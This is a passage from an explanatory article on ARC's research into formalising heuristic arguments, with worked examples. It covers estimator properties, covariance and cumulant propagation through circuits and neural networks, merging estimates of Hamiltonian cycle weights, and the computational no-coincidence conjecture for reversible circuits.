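A programmer might satisfy either condition "by fiat". For iterated estimation, this could be a special rule that recognises expressions of the form Ẽ(Y, Π) and returns Ẽ(Y, Π′). The estimator would then satisfy the condition without being any better at estimating. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code, so they don't determine what it should return for any simple input.

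Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer Ẽ with a real average over a specified collection of similar problems. They call an estimator accurate with respect to a quantity X if its error is uncorrelated with X, meaning that the average of (Y − Ẽ(Y, Π))X is zero. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁. Linear regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum to data, always gives accurate estimates in this sense, but the weights are difficult to calculate.

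They tried this first on the average product of n random variables that follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. For four variables, it is a sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into pairs:

Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how two variables move together. With 20 variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms, so an argument might calculate only a cleverly chosen part of it. Combining two such partial sums by regression requires the number of terms they share. The paper proves that counting these shared terms is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Sampling can approximate the count, but the method the paper analyses can become extremely slow when the two arguments overlap almost completely. The paper conjectures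 that no efficient program can combine such arguments with perfect accuracy, by regression or otherwise.

A second attempt failed for a different reason. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three versions of the presumption of independence estimate it from the row totals, the column totals and the grand total, and give 10.5, 12 and 12.5. Regression can combine such estimates accurately, but it returns a negative number for some matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. It is more natural to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate, which gives 10.08 here, but this rule isn't accurate in the technical sense. The researchers concluded that accuracy was the wrong formal version of their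 principle, and left open what the right one would be.

### What an efficient program can and can't do for circuits

More definite results exist for logical circuits, where the goal is to estimate the fraction of inputs for which the output is 1. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), starts with 3-SAT formulas. If we choose at random which of the three variables in each clause to negate, a clause is true with probability 7/8, so a formula with k clauses is true for a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of inputs on average.

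Each variable provides a way to improve on this. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₄).

The starting estimate is (7/8)² = 49/64. Looking only at x₁, which appears once plain and once negated, lowers the estimate to 48/64, because either value makes one clause true and leaves the other with a 3/4 chance. Looking only at x₂, which is plain both times, gives 50/64, because half the time it makes both clauses true. The other two variables each appear only once and change nothing. Neyman's regression adds up the changes, which cancel here, leaving 49/64. The true fraction is 48/64. On 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, this method explained 78% of the variation in the true answer. Looking at pairs of variables as well would explain more.

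Neyman then gives a general program, G_lin, which satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. It also runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For circuits, linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with one input bit set to 0 and to 1. The program works in four steps:

1. It checks each argument and keeps those that are valid proofs of a linear inequality between the output fractions of some circuits.
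2. It adds the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed.
3. It finds a set of numbers that satisfies all of these constraints.
4. It fits a simple model of the circuit's output on individual inputs to those numbers, and averages the model over the inputs in question.

G_lin returns exactly the regression estimate when given proofs of the starting estimate and of the estimate from each variable, so it can use proofs to reach a conclusion that none of them proves.

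Its estimates can still be unreasonable, because many sets of numbers usually satisfy the constraints and step 3 takes whichever one the solver finds. A more principled choice would be the centre of all the possible solutions, but that breaks another of the six properties. If we know nothing about three circuits, the centre gives each an estimate of 1/2, as it should. If we then add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, along with the inequalities that relate it to them, the estimate for each of the original circuits rises to 14/25, even though those inequalities hold for any three circuits and so tell us nothing new about these ones.

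It seems reasonable to require that an estimated fraction always lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time program can guarantee this together with linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. P = PP would give a fast way to count the solutions of a logical formula. It would also imply P = NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the result.

The proof shows that a program with all three properties could compute the exact fraction of solutions for any particular formula, a counting problem that nobody can solve efficiently. Consider one large circuit that takes as input both the values of the variables and the choice of which ones to negate. We give the program a proof that the circuit outputs 1 for exactly (7/8)ᵏ of all inputs. For each clause, we also give it short proofs that the output is 0 on every block of inputs that makes the clause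 false. The estimates within such a block must average zero and can't be negative, so they are all zero. The remaining estimates can't exceed 1, so they must all equal 1 for the overall average to be (7/8)ᵏ. Since the estimates are now correct for every input, linearity forces the program's estimate for each formula to equal its exact fraction of solutions.

If P and PP differ, an estimator that keeps linearity and respect for proofs must therefore return some "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. A user who notices one can fix it by supplying a proof that the fraction lies between 0 and 1, but no fast program can rule out all such errors in advance. The main candidate in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, tracks chosen correlations through a circuit. It also often returned impossible values.

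### Two meanings of "machine-checkable"

Once someone has fixed an estimator, anyone can run it on a set of arguments and confirm the number it returns. In this sense a heuristic argument, whoever wrote it, is as checkable as a Lean proof.

A program can check the number, but no program checks whether the estimator deserves trust. An estimator that accepted the argument about consecutive primes would return the same wrong answer on every rerun. Proof checkers have a precise standard called soundness, which requires them to accept only valid proofs. People can study the rules of logic once, and can even prove that a particular checker applies them correctly, as Breitner did. Estimators have only the list of desirable properties, which is incomplete, and Neyman writes that he isn't convinced it contains the right ones. Two versions of G_lin with different solvers could both satisfy linearity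 and respect for proofs, yet return different numbers from the same arguments. The acceptance test doesn't settle whether an estimator deserves trust, because people have to decide which arguments are convincing and which revisions would be surprising.

Trust can also come from a track record, as in logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement of logic, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7. In the 2024 paper's description, the program receives a proof of some logical fact each day. It keeps a large collection of methods for assigning probabilities and gives more weight to those that have done well so far.

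A logical inductor would eventually come to rely on heuristic arguments if they kept making good predictions, but only because of that record. It doesn't take arguments as input, so showing it the heuristic case for the twin prime conjecture would not change the probability it assigns to the conjecture. Christiano and colleagues remark that mathematicians similarly trust the presumption of independence largely because it has worked. They also think that theories of inductive reasoning could help set the standards for judging an estimator, but could not replace one.

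### Do statistics and logic belong in one system?

A critic who worked with ARC for about three months came to think that the whole project rested on a confusion. On this view, number theory uses both statistical and logical reasoning, but that doesn't mean a single formal language covers both, just as DNA's having a chemistry and carrying information doesn't imply a joint theory of chemistry and information. The critic also thought the success of simple random models of the primes shows only that simple models are often a good guess.

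The critic also objected that the independence of two parts of a circuit is itself a mathematical question, so it has to be settled by proof for each circuit. On this view, the presumption of independence only adds some extra axioms to ordinary logic, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one set of axioms to another.

The best reply comes from the same critic, who later withdrew the general objection after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a circuit almost never outputs 1. The reason may be partly logical, for instance that a certain step always produces a 0, and partly statistical, for instance that the output is 1 only if a hundred apparently unrelated bits all agree. Neither part fully explains the behaviour alone, so a program that estimates how often the circuit outputs 1 has to combine them in one calculation.

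The Riemann hypothesis shows that a statistical argument and a proof can address the same question. A circuit could test one case of the hypothesis for each input and output 1 if it finds a violation. Until November 2026, the best reasons for expecting it never to output 1 included a statistical argument, Denjoy's comparison with coin flips. Now there is a proof. A good estimator should accept either argument as an answer to the question about the circuit.

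The critic responds to the worry that everything reduces to logic by pointing out that equations in whole numbers can encode any logical statement, yet mathematicians have developed methods for such equations that are useful in their own right. G_lin gives this reply some further support, because it takes ordinary proofs as input and returns a statistical estimate. But G_lin doesn't answer the complaint about arbitrary axioms, because its estimate depends heavily on which solution its solver picks.

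The critic still thinks the twin primes are a misleading introduction, because the deep results about them look nothing like the small logical and statistical pieces that would explain a circuit. The critic also thinks no theory of this kind will uncover structure that someone has hidden with cryptography. The critic advised ARC to spend less effort on universal questions about logic and more on particular systems, where researchers can say which independence assumptions are reasonable and test them.

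## How can a program compute an estimate from the structure of a calculation?

A program can follow the calculation one step at a time, keep a short summary of the values each step might produce, and use default assumptions for whatever the summary leaves out. The methods below differ mainly in how much information they keep. The simplest, mean propagation, keeps only the average at each step.

Take a circuit with three input bits, each a fair coin flip:

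C = (z₁ AND z₂) XOR (z₂ AND z₃).

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If we presume that a gate's inputs are independent and are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq, and an XOR gate with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The estimate for each AND gate in C is therefore 1/4, and the estimate for the output is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

The true probability is 1/4, because C outputs 1 for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The two AND gates share the input z₂, so they tend to be 1 together, and the XOR gate then outputs 0. If every input and every gate fed into only one later gate, the inputs to each gate would be independent and mean propagation would be exact. Mean propagation also takes very little computation, with one small calculation per gate.

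Mean propagation's errors can grow quickly when a calculation has many steps. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the method to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and that change according to a fixed rule about their eight neighbours. If each cell starts alive with probability 10%, independently of the others, mean propagation gives 5% after one step, which is correct. After two steps it gives about 0.75%, which is far too low because the live cells have begun to cluster, and a cell with live neighbours is much more likely to survive than the average density suggests. Over more steps, the method predicts that almost no live cells remain, but in the real game stable clumps survive indefinitely.

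### Tracking pairs

The obvious fix is to keep some information about how values vary together. Covariance propagation stores the mean of every step and the covariance of every pair of steps, where Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues describe this method for circuits made of additions and multiplications. Logical gates fit this form, since a AND b is ab and a XOR b is a + b − 2ab.

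Additions cause no trouble, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and covariances add up in the same way. For a product XY, the mean is E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), which is also exact. The difficulty comes with the covariance between XY and some other value W, which depends on how all three behave together, and the program has only stored pairs. By default it treats the three as jointly normal, which means that they follow the bell curve extended to several variables. This gives

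Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[Y]Cov(X, W) + E[X]Cov(Y, W).

The usual argument for choosing the normal distribution is that it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, so in a sense it adds the least information beyond these. Christiano and his co-authors also remark that if the truth differs from it, nobody can say in advance in which direction.

A circuit with n gates has about n² pairs of gates, and most of their covariances may be close to zero. A faster version calculates covariances only for the pairs on a list and sets the rest to zero. This list is the explanation π, a string that the estimator receives along with the circuit.

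In the circuit above, write a for the left AND gate and b for the right one. Suppose the explanation lists three pairs: z₂ with itself, z₂ with b, and a with b. The program then works as follows:

1. A fair bit has variance 1/4, so Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1/4.
2. Since b = z₂z₃, the product rule gives Cov(b, z₂) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
3. Since a = z₁z₂, the same rule gives Cov(a, b) = 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
4. The chance that both AND gates are 1 is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8.
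5. The estimate for the output is 1/4 + 1/4 − 2 × 1/8 = 1/4.

This is the right answer. The terms that the program set to zero along the way really are zero here, so nothing was lost.

An explanation that lists only the pair (a, b) fails. To calculate the covariance of a and b, the program needs the covariance of z₂ and b. Because that pair isn't on the list, the program uses zero, and the estimate goes back to 3/8. The explanation has to trace the correlation back to the shared input, not just assert that the two gates are correlated. The program then calculates the size of the correlation.

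If several people submit explanations, the program combines the lists and runs once on the result, so repeats and order make no difference. The running time grows with the number of gates plus the number of listed pairs.

An explanation can also describe a chain of events. In ARC's Game of Life example, two sensors lie 25 cells apart along a diagonal, and each detects a live cell 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but the observed figure is 0.01%. The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally at one cell every four steps. An explanation that describes the glider, gives the chance that one is present at the start and follows its path raises the estimate to about 0.004%, forty times the estimate that assumes independence. This is still too low, partly because gliders can also form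 later.

### One layer of a neural network

The same idea works for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network whose layers alternate between two operations. The first multiplies the list of incoming numbers by a matrix of weights A and adds a fixed list b. The second applies a function to each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu (2025) works through the details for normally distributed inputs in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*.

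If the numbers entering a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the matrix step turns these into Aμ + b and AΣAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. No approximation is needed. For ReLU, the program assumes that the incoming numbers are jointly normal. A number with mean m and standard deviation s then has an average after ReLU of

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left. The covariance of two numbers after ReLU has no such closed formula. It can be found by numerical integration in two dimensions. Alternatively, the program can apply ReLU to one number at a time and refit the normal distribution after each, which needs only simple formulas but adds an approximation at every neuron. Wu prefers the numerical route as the more accurate and efficient of the two.

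A network with three neurons shows how the covariances affect the estimate. The input x is standard normal. Two neurons calculate ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the third applies ReLU to their sum minus 1. The first two each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and their covariance is −0.159 because one of them is always zero. The true average output is 0.167. With the covariance included, the variance of the sum is 0.363 and the formula above gives an estimate of 0.153. Setting the covariance to zero raises the variance to 0.682 and the estimate to 0.238.

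The small remaining error arises because the program treats the sum of the first two neurons as a symmetric bell curve. That sum is |x|, which is never negative and has a long tail on one side. Covariance propagation captures nothing about a distribution's shape except its width, so it becomes less accurate as a network's internal values depart from the normal distribution. For a layer of d neurons, the matrix step takes about d³ operations by the standard method, compared with about d² for running the layer on a single input.

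### Cumulants

A program that tracks only pairs of variables can also miss a dependence entirely. Let x and y be independent fair bits, and let w be x XOR y. Any two of these three bits are independent, so every covariance is zero, and the program estimates a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 0, because w is 0 whenever x and y are both 1.

To go beyond pairs, a program needs a way to say how much of the relationship among several quantities is new, in the sense that it doesn't already follow from smaller groups. Joint cumulants, written κ, measure this. The cumulant of one quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For larger groups, the definition is that the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each term multiplies the cumulants of the groups. For three quantities this reads

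E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

So κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for. For the three bits above, it is −1/8. The joint cumulant of a group of quantities is zero if some of them are independent of all the others. This suggests generalising the presumption of independence by assuming that the joint cumulant of n quantities is zero unless there is evidence of an interaction among all n. For two quantities, this is the original rule E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For three, it agrees with treating them as jointly normal, since all cumulants of a normal distribution above the second are zero.

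The cumulant rule gives a definite answer for the three values that each equal 1 with probability 0.5, where any two both equal 1 with probability 0.4. Each covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the estimate is 0.125 + 3 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.35, the middle of the possible range.

### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues present in an appendix to their 2022 paper, carries cumulants through a calculation made of additions and multiplications. The program stores a table with one cumulant for each group of steps it tracks. A group can contain the same step more than once, which lets the table include variances. The program fills in the table in the order the calculation runs.

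A constant c has mean c and no other nonzero cumulants. An input drawn from the standard normal distribution has variance 1, and all its other cumulants are zero. For a sum, with R standing for the other members of the group,

κ(X + Y, R) = κ(X, R) + κ(Y, R).

For a product,

κ(XY, R) = κ(X, Y, R) + the sum of κ(X, R₁)κ(Y, R₂) over all ways of splitting R into two parts R₁ and R₂, either of which may be empty.

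Both rules are exact identities. If R contains a single value W and we drop the three-way term κ(X, Y, W), the second becomes the covariance rule given earlier.

The program approximates only when a rule needs a cumulant that is not in the table, in which case it uses zero. The product rule replaces one member of a group, XY, with two, X and Y, so it needs cumulants of larger groups. A program that tracks groups of at most k steps therefore always has to drop some cumulants. Keeping them all would make the answer exact, but the table would usually be far too big.

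An explanation is again a list, this time of groups of any size. The computation needed to track every group rises steeply with the size of the groups. A calculation with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four. With an explanation, the running time grows roughly as the square of the length of the list, so the program can track a few very large groups if somebody knows which ones matter. Christiano and his co-authors point out that for large groups this can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

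They found in practice that the estimates kept improving as they spent more computation on higher cumulants, though the paper reports no experiments. They claim only that setting an unknown cumulant to zero is better than ignoring the information in the smaller groups, not that zero is the right default. It isn't a safe default either, since it is easy to construct circuits for which even covariance propagation does worse than no method at all.

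### Probabilities below zero

Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each has probability 1/3. What is the chance that all three happen? The answer is obviously zero. But suppose a program knows only the means and the covariances. Any two events never happen together, so each covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. With the three-way cumulant set to zero, the estimate is

1/27 + 3 × (−1/9) × (1/3) = −2/27,

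or about −7%. By linearity, the program also gives a probability of 107% that at least one of the three doesn't happen.

The result, −2/27, would be correct if the three variables were jointly normal with these means and covariances. But the original variables can only be 0 or 1, and the program has kept no record of that restriction.

A related failure occurs when the program tracks the covariances of only some pairs of variables. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the program isn't told to track the covariance of X and Z, it assumes that covariance is zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. A one-line proof shows that the average of a square can't be negative, so cumulant propagation breaks the rule that an estimator must respect proofs. It satisfies the other five properties on the list from 2022.

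A better default here is to set the covariance of X and Z to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is what it should be if they are connected only through Y. This choice also maximises entropy, and it changes the estimate to 0.42. When each variable in a chain is linked to the next, filling in the missing covariances this way always gives a possible answer, and a program can do it in time proportional to the length of the chain.

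This repair doesn't work for higher cumulants. Suppose a single variable has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0, and a fourth cumulant of 100. If the program sets the sixth cumulant to 0, it estimates the average of (100X − X³)² as about −9,000, but the average of a square can't be negative. The program can't use the distribution of greatest entropy with these cumulants instead, because there isn't one. We can get as close as we like to the entropy of a bell curve by adding a tiny chance of a very distant value, but as that chance shrinks and the value moves further out, the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In other cases a distribution of greatest entropy exists, but nobody knows how to approximate it in polynomial time.

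The program could replace negative estimates with zero. Christiano and his co-authors reject this because it throws away the information that went into the estimate and breaks linearity. It also amounts to assuming that the terms left out exactly cancel the terms already counted, which is an odd default. In 2022 they thought a better algorithm probably existed. Neyman's later theorem suggests that even a fast algorithm that is linear and respects proofs would sometimes return impossible values.

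### Fitting a simple family at every step

Wu's thesis describes these methods more generally as deduction-projection estimators, which alternate between deduction and projection steps. A deduction step calculates exactly how the next part of the computation changes the current distribution. The result is usually too complicated to handle, so a projection step replaces it with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. The estimate would be exact if the program skipped every projection.

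Covariance propagation through a network is the standard example. At each layer, the program replaces the distribution with the closest normal distribution, which is the one with the same means and covariances. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions. Because the program keeps a valid distribution at every layer, it can't produce a negative variance, as the version with missing pairs can. Wu notes, however, that cumulant propagation beyond the second order can't naturally be read as a projection onto a simpler set of distributions.

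Projection would be unnecessary if some family of distributions kept its form through every layer of the network, because a program could then carry it to the output without approximation. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) describes it as intuitively clear that no meaningful family does so, given how many different functions a network can represent. It also names two older statistical methods that project in the same way, assumed density filtering and expectation propagation.

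Different families give different estimates of the same quantity. Suppose we draw a point in the plane from a standard normal distribution and want the probability that it falls inside both of two half-planes. Their edges pass through the centre of the distribution, and the directions pointing straight into them are 60 degrees apart. The true probability is 1/3, while the presumption of independence gives 1/4. Wu's version of covariance propagation gives 0.334. It replaces the distribution of points inside the first half-plane with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariances, then calculates how much of that normal distribution lies in the second half-plane.

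*ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) describes a method that instead uses polynomials, for the harder problem of many random half-spaces in many dimensions. The program starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each half-space, it multiplies the current function by a function that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree. The average of the last polynomial is the estimate. In the two-dimensional example, polynomials of degree 0 give 1/4, the same as presuming independence, and polynomials of degree 1 give 0.330. Higher degrees give more accurate estimates but take longer to compute.

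Both families can assign positive probability to impossible events. If the two half-planes point in opposite directions, they share only an edge, so the true probability of landing in both is zero. Fitting a normal distribution gives 4.6%, because a bell curve has some probability everywhere, and the degree-1 polynomial gives 9.1%. Wu's estimate also depends on the order in which the program applies the half-spaces, although the true probability doesn't.

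A richer family of distributions can follow more structure but takes more computation. Wu also studied small recurrent networks that read a list of n numbers one at a time and had to find the position of the second-largest. For these, his program keeps a weighted collection of normal distributions. At every ReLU, it splits each distribution in two, one for the case where the neuron is active and one for the case where it outputs zero. Within each piece, the network is then just a matrix multiplication. With eight numbers and six neurons there could be more than 10¹⁶ pieces, so after each split the program keeps only the C most probable, usually 10,000. The running time is proportional to Cn³d, where d is the number of neurons. The estimate misses any behaviour that occurs only in discarded pieces, which matters if the purpose is to find rare failures.

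It isn't clear what role explanations play here. Wu suggests two possibilities. Explanations may have disappeared, because whoever designs an estimator for a particular kind of problem builds the insight into it. Or the choice of family may itself be the explanation.

### Merging two arguments

In cumulant propagation, combining two explanations only requires joining two lists. Combining arguments is harder when they give different estimates of the same quantity. Christiano and colleagues study this using the problem of estimating the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a network of points. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. Each link between points has a weight, and a cycle's weight is the product of the weights of its links. Even deciding whether any cycle has a nonzero weight is NP-hard, so computing the exact total is impractical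 for large networks.

With three points, we can check everything by hand. Let the weights be:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – |

There are two cycles. A→B→C→A has weight 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and A→C→B→A has weight 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so the correct total is 10.

The crudest estimate uses only the average weight of a link, which is 2. There are two cycles of three links each, so S₀ = 2 × 2³ = 16. A better estimate uses the fact that each cycle leaves every point exactly once. The links leaving A, B and C have average weights 3, 1 and 2, so S_out = 2 × (3 × 1 × 2) = 12. Each cycle also enters every point exactly once, so the same method works for incoming links. Their average weights are 1, 3.5 and 1.5, so S_in = 2 × (1 × 3.5 × 1.5) = 10.5.

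Both arguments are reasonable, and each ignores what the other takes into account. To merge them, imagine drawing three links at random, with heavier links proportionally more likely. S_out rests on the exact chance that the draw contains one link out of every point, and S_in on the exact chance that it contains one link into every point. Nobody has an efficient way to calculate the chance of both, so we presume once more that the two events are independent. The merged estimate is then

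S_in × S_out / S₀ = 10.5 × 12 / 16 ≈ 7.9.

If all the weights were equal, all four estimates would equal the true total. In this example, the merged estimate is further from 10 than either of the two it combines. Christiano and his co-authors found that merging helps for many kinds of network. But when a few links are much heavier than the rest, the merged estimate can be much worse than even S₀.

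They traced the problem to a correlation that the merger doesn't account for. If the same link is drawn twice, some point has two outgoing links and some point has two incoming ones, so both conditions fail together. They correct for this by presuming independence only among draws without repeats. Here the three draws are all different with probability 45.1%, compared with 55.6% if the weights were equal. The correction multiplies the estimate by 55.6/45.1, or about 1.23, which brings it to 9.7. For larger networks the chance of a repeat is hard to calculate, so they estimate it by presuming that repeats of different links are independent. In their tests the corrected merger was typically much better than S_in or S_out.

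When some weights are negative, S_in and S_out can have opposite signs, so the merger has to estimate the positive and negative cycles separately and subtract. If the two totals nearly cancel, a small error in either becomes a large relative error in the result.

All of these estimates take little computation, since they need little more than the table's row and column sums. None of them accounts for whether the chosen links form a single loop. Suppose the points fall into two groups with no links between them. Every point can still have links in and out, so the estimates come out positive, but no route can visit all the points and the correct total is zero. Bringing the estimate down would require a further argument based on the gap between the groups.

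## Does every surprising regularity have an explanation a machine could check?

Nobody knows, and mathematicians may never be able to prove an answer. The question matters because a program that weighs heuristic arguments can recognise a true claim only if somebody can give it an argument for that claim. If some facts about circuits or neural networks have no explanation of manageable length, even a perfect program of this kind could not recognise them.

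### Coincidences in mathematics

Timothy Gowers proposed in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. He calls this the no-coincidence principle.

One of Gowers's examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. No one has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. He argues that if π weren't normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible in the first million digits, but the first 62.8 trillion show none.

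The principle is different from expecting patterns to continue. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and anyone who saw only the twelve nines would guess that it is a whole number. It is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny but not zero, which explains both why the nines appear and why they stop.

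An explanation for a regularity also doesn't have to be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. Mathematicians had a heuristic explanation for this pattern while their proofs still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers restricts the principle to natural statements, which are roughly those that don't depend on arbitrary constants. Without this restriction, the principle would be false. For example, we could look up the twenty digits of π starting at the millionth place and then state that π has those digits there. A random sequence would match with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the match needs no explanation because we chose the statement to fit the digits.

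The principle has no proof. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes it in *Opinion 90* as an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted.

### The conjecture about reversible circuits

In Appendix C of their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues conjecture that every true statement has a heuristic argument for its plausibility. The argument only has to show that the statement's truth wouldn't be an extraordinary accident, not that the statement is probably true.

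That is too vague to prove or refute, so in 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version for one kind of circuit. Neyman published it in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits and are reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

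The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an explanation π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, there is an explanation π that makes V accept. The length of π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

Neyman suggests drawing the random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. Every gate acts on three randomly assigned wires, and its function is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

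ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1, but this failed for two reasons. Some natural kinds of random circuit nearly always have a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. And a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without an explanation. Property P is much harder to test this way. In a typical random circuit, only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs violates it, so for n = 100, finding a violation by random testing would take around 10³⁰ runs.

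### Why a random circuit almost never has the property

Suppose that a random circuit acts like a random shuffling of all strings of 3n bits. The number of inputs ending in n zeros is 2^(2n), because the other 2n bits are free. Each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). If we presume that these events are independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

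For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is about 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits of the size Neyman describes, so we wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by chance.

Some circuits do have it, though. The simplest negates every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Another kind keeps one bit separate from the rest. A random gate passes a given bit on to one of its outputs, unchanged or flipped, with probability 3/35. Suppose this happens in all 400 layers to a bit that starts in one of the last 20 positions, and the bit finishes in one of those positions with its value flipped. If the input ends in 20 zeros, this bit starts as 0 and ends as 1, so the output can't end in 20 zeros. The probability of this is roughly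 10^(−426), far greater than 10^(−455,000). An explanation for such a circuit could list the bit's position after each layer, and the verifier could confirm it by checking 400 gates.

So if a large circuit has the property, special structure is a far more likely cause than chance. ARC has looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with the property. According to a reply under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the structure behind it was immediately obvious. For large circuits, ARC relies on the same intuition as Gowers.

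### Evidence short of proof

The explanation in the last example amounts to a proof, but the conjecture doesn't require one. The verifier may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as it does so for only a small fraction of random circuits.

ARC gives an example in which the verifier has to accept some circuits that lack the property. Each circuit in the example leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. If the input ends in n zeros, the scrambled part has only 2^n possible starting values, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). The chance that none does, so that the circuit has the property, is about 1/e, or 37%. There may be no further structure that distinguishes these circuits from the other 63% or so. The verifier must accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, so it should be enough to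 point out that the first n bits are unchanged. The verifier will then also accept the circuits of this kind that lack the property. This barely raises its error rate, because a random circuit almost never leaves n bits unchanged.

Acceptance therefore means that the circuit has some structure that could plausibly give it the property, which is much weaker than a checked proof that the circuit has the property.

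If the verifier instead had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, any explanation it accepted would be a proof, and every circuit with P would need a short one. From any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D outputs 1 on x, and otherwise flips every bit of z. It has P exactly when D never outputs 1, so short proofs of P would give every logical formula without a solution a short proof that it has none. This would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe to be false.

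Allowing errors on 1% of random circuits makes the task easier because most random circuits look random. The verifier could first count the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured. It would then need to examine only circuits that look typical.

### Attempts to settle it

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture, a counterexample, or a refutation based on a standard assumption. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that very likely works.

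Disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem. This is because if NP equalled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof, and a proof checker could serve as the verifier. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* makes this point, although its author is inclined to think the conjecture false. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption about translating one problem into another, the conjecture implies a stronger version. In this version, the verifier's error rate on random circuits without the property can be made arbitrarily small, but its running time may grow very quickly as the permitted error shrinks.

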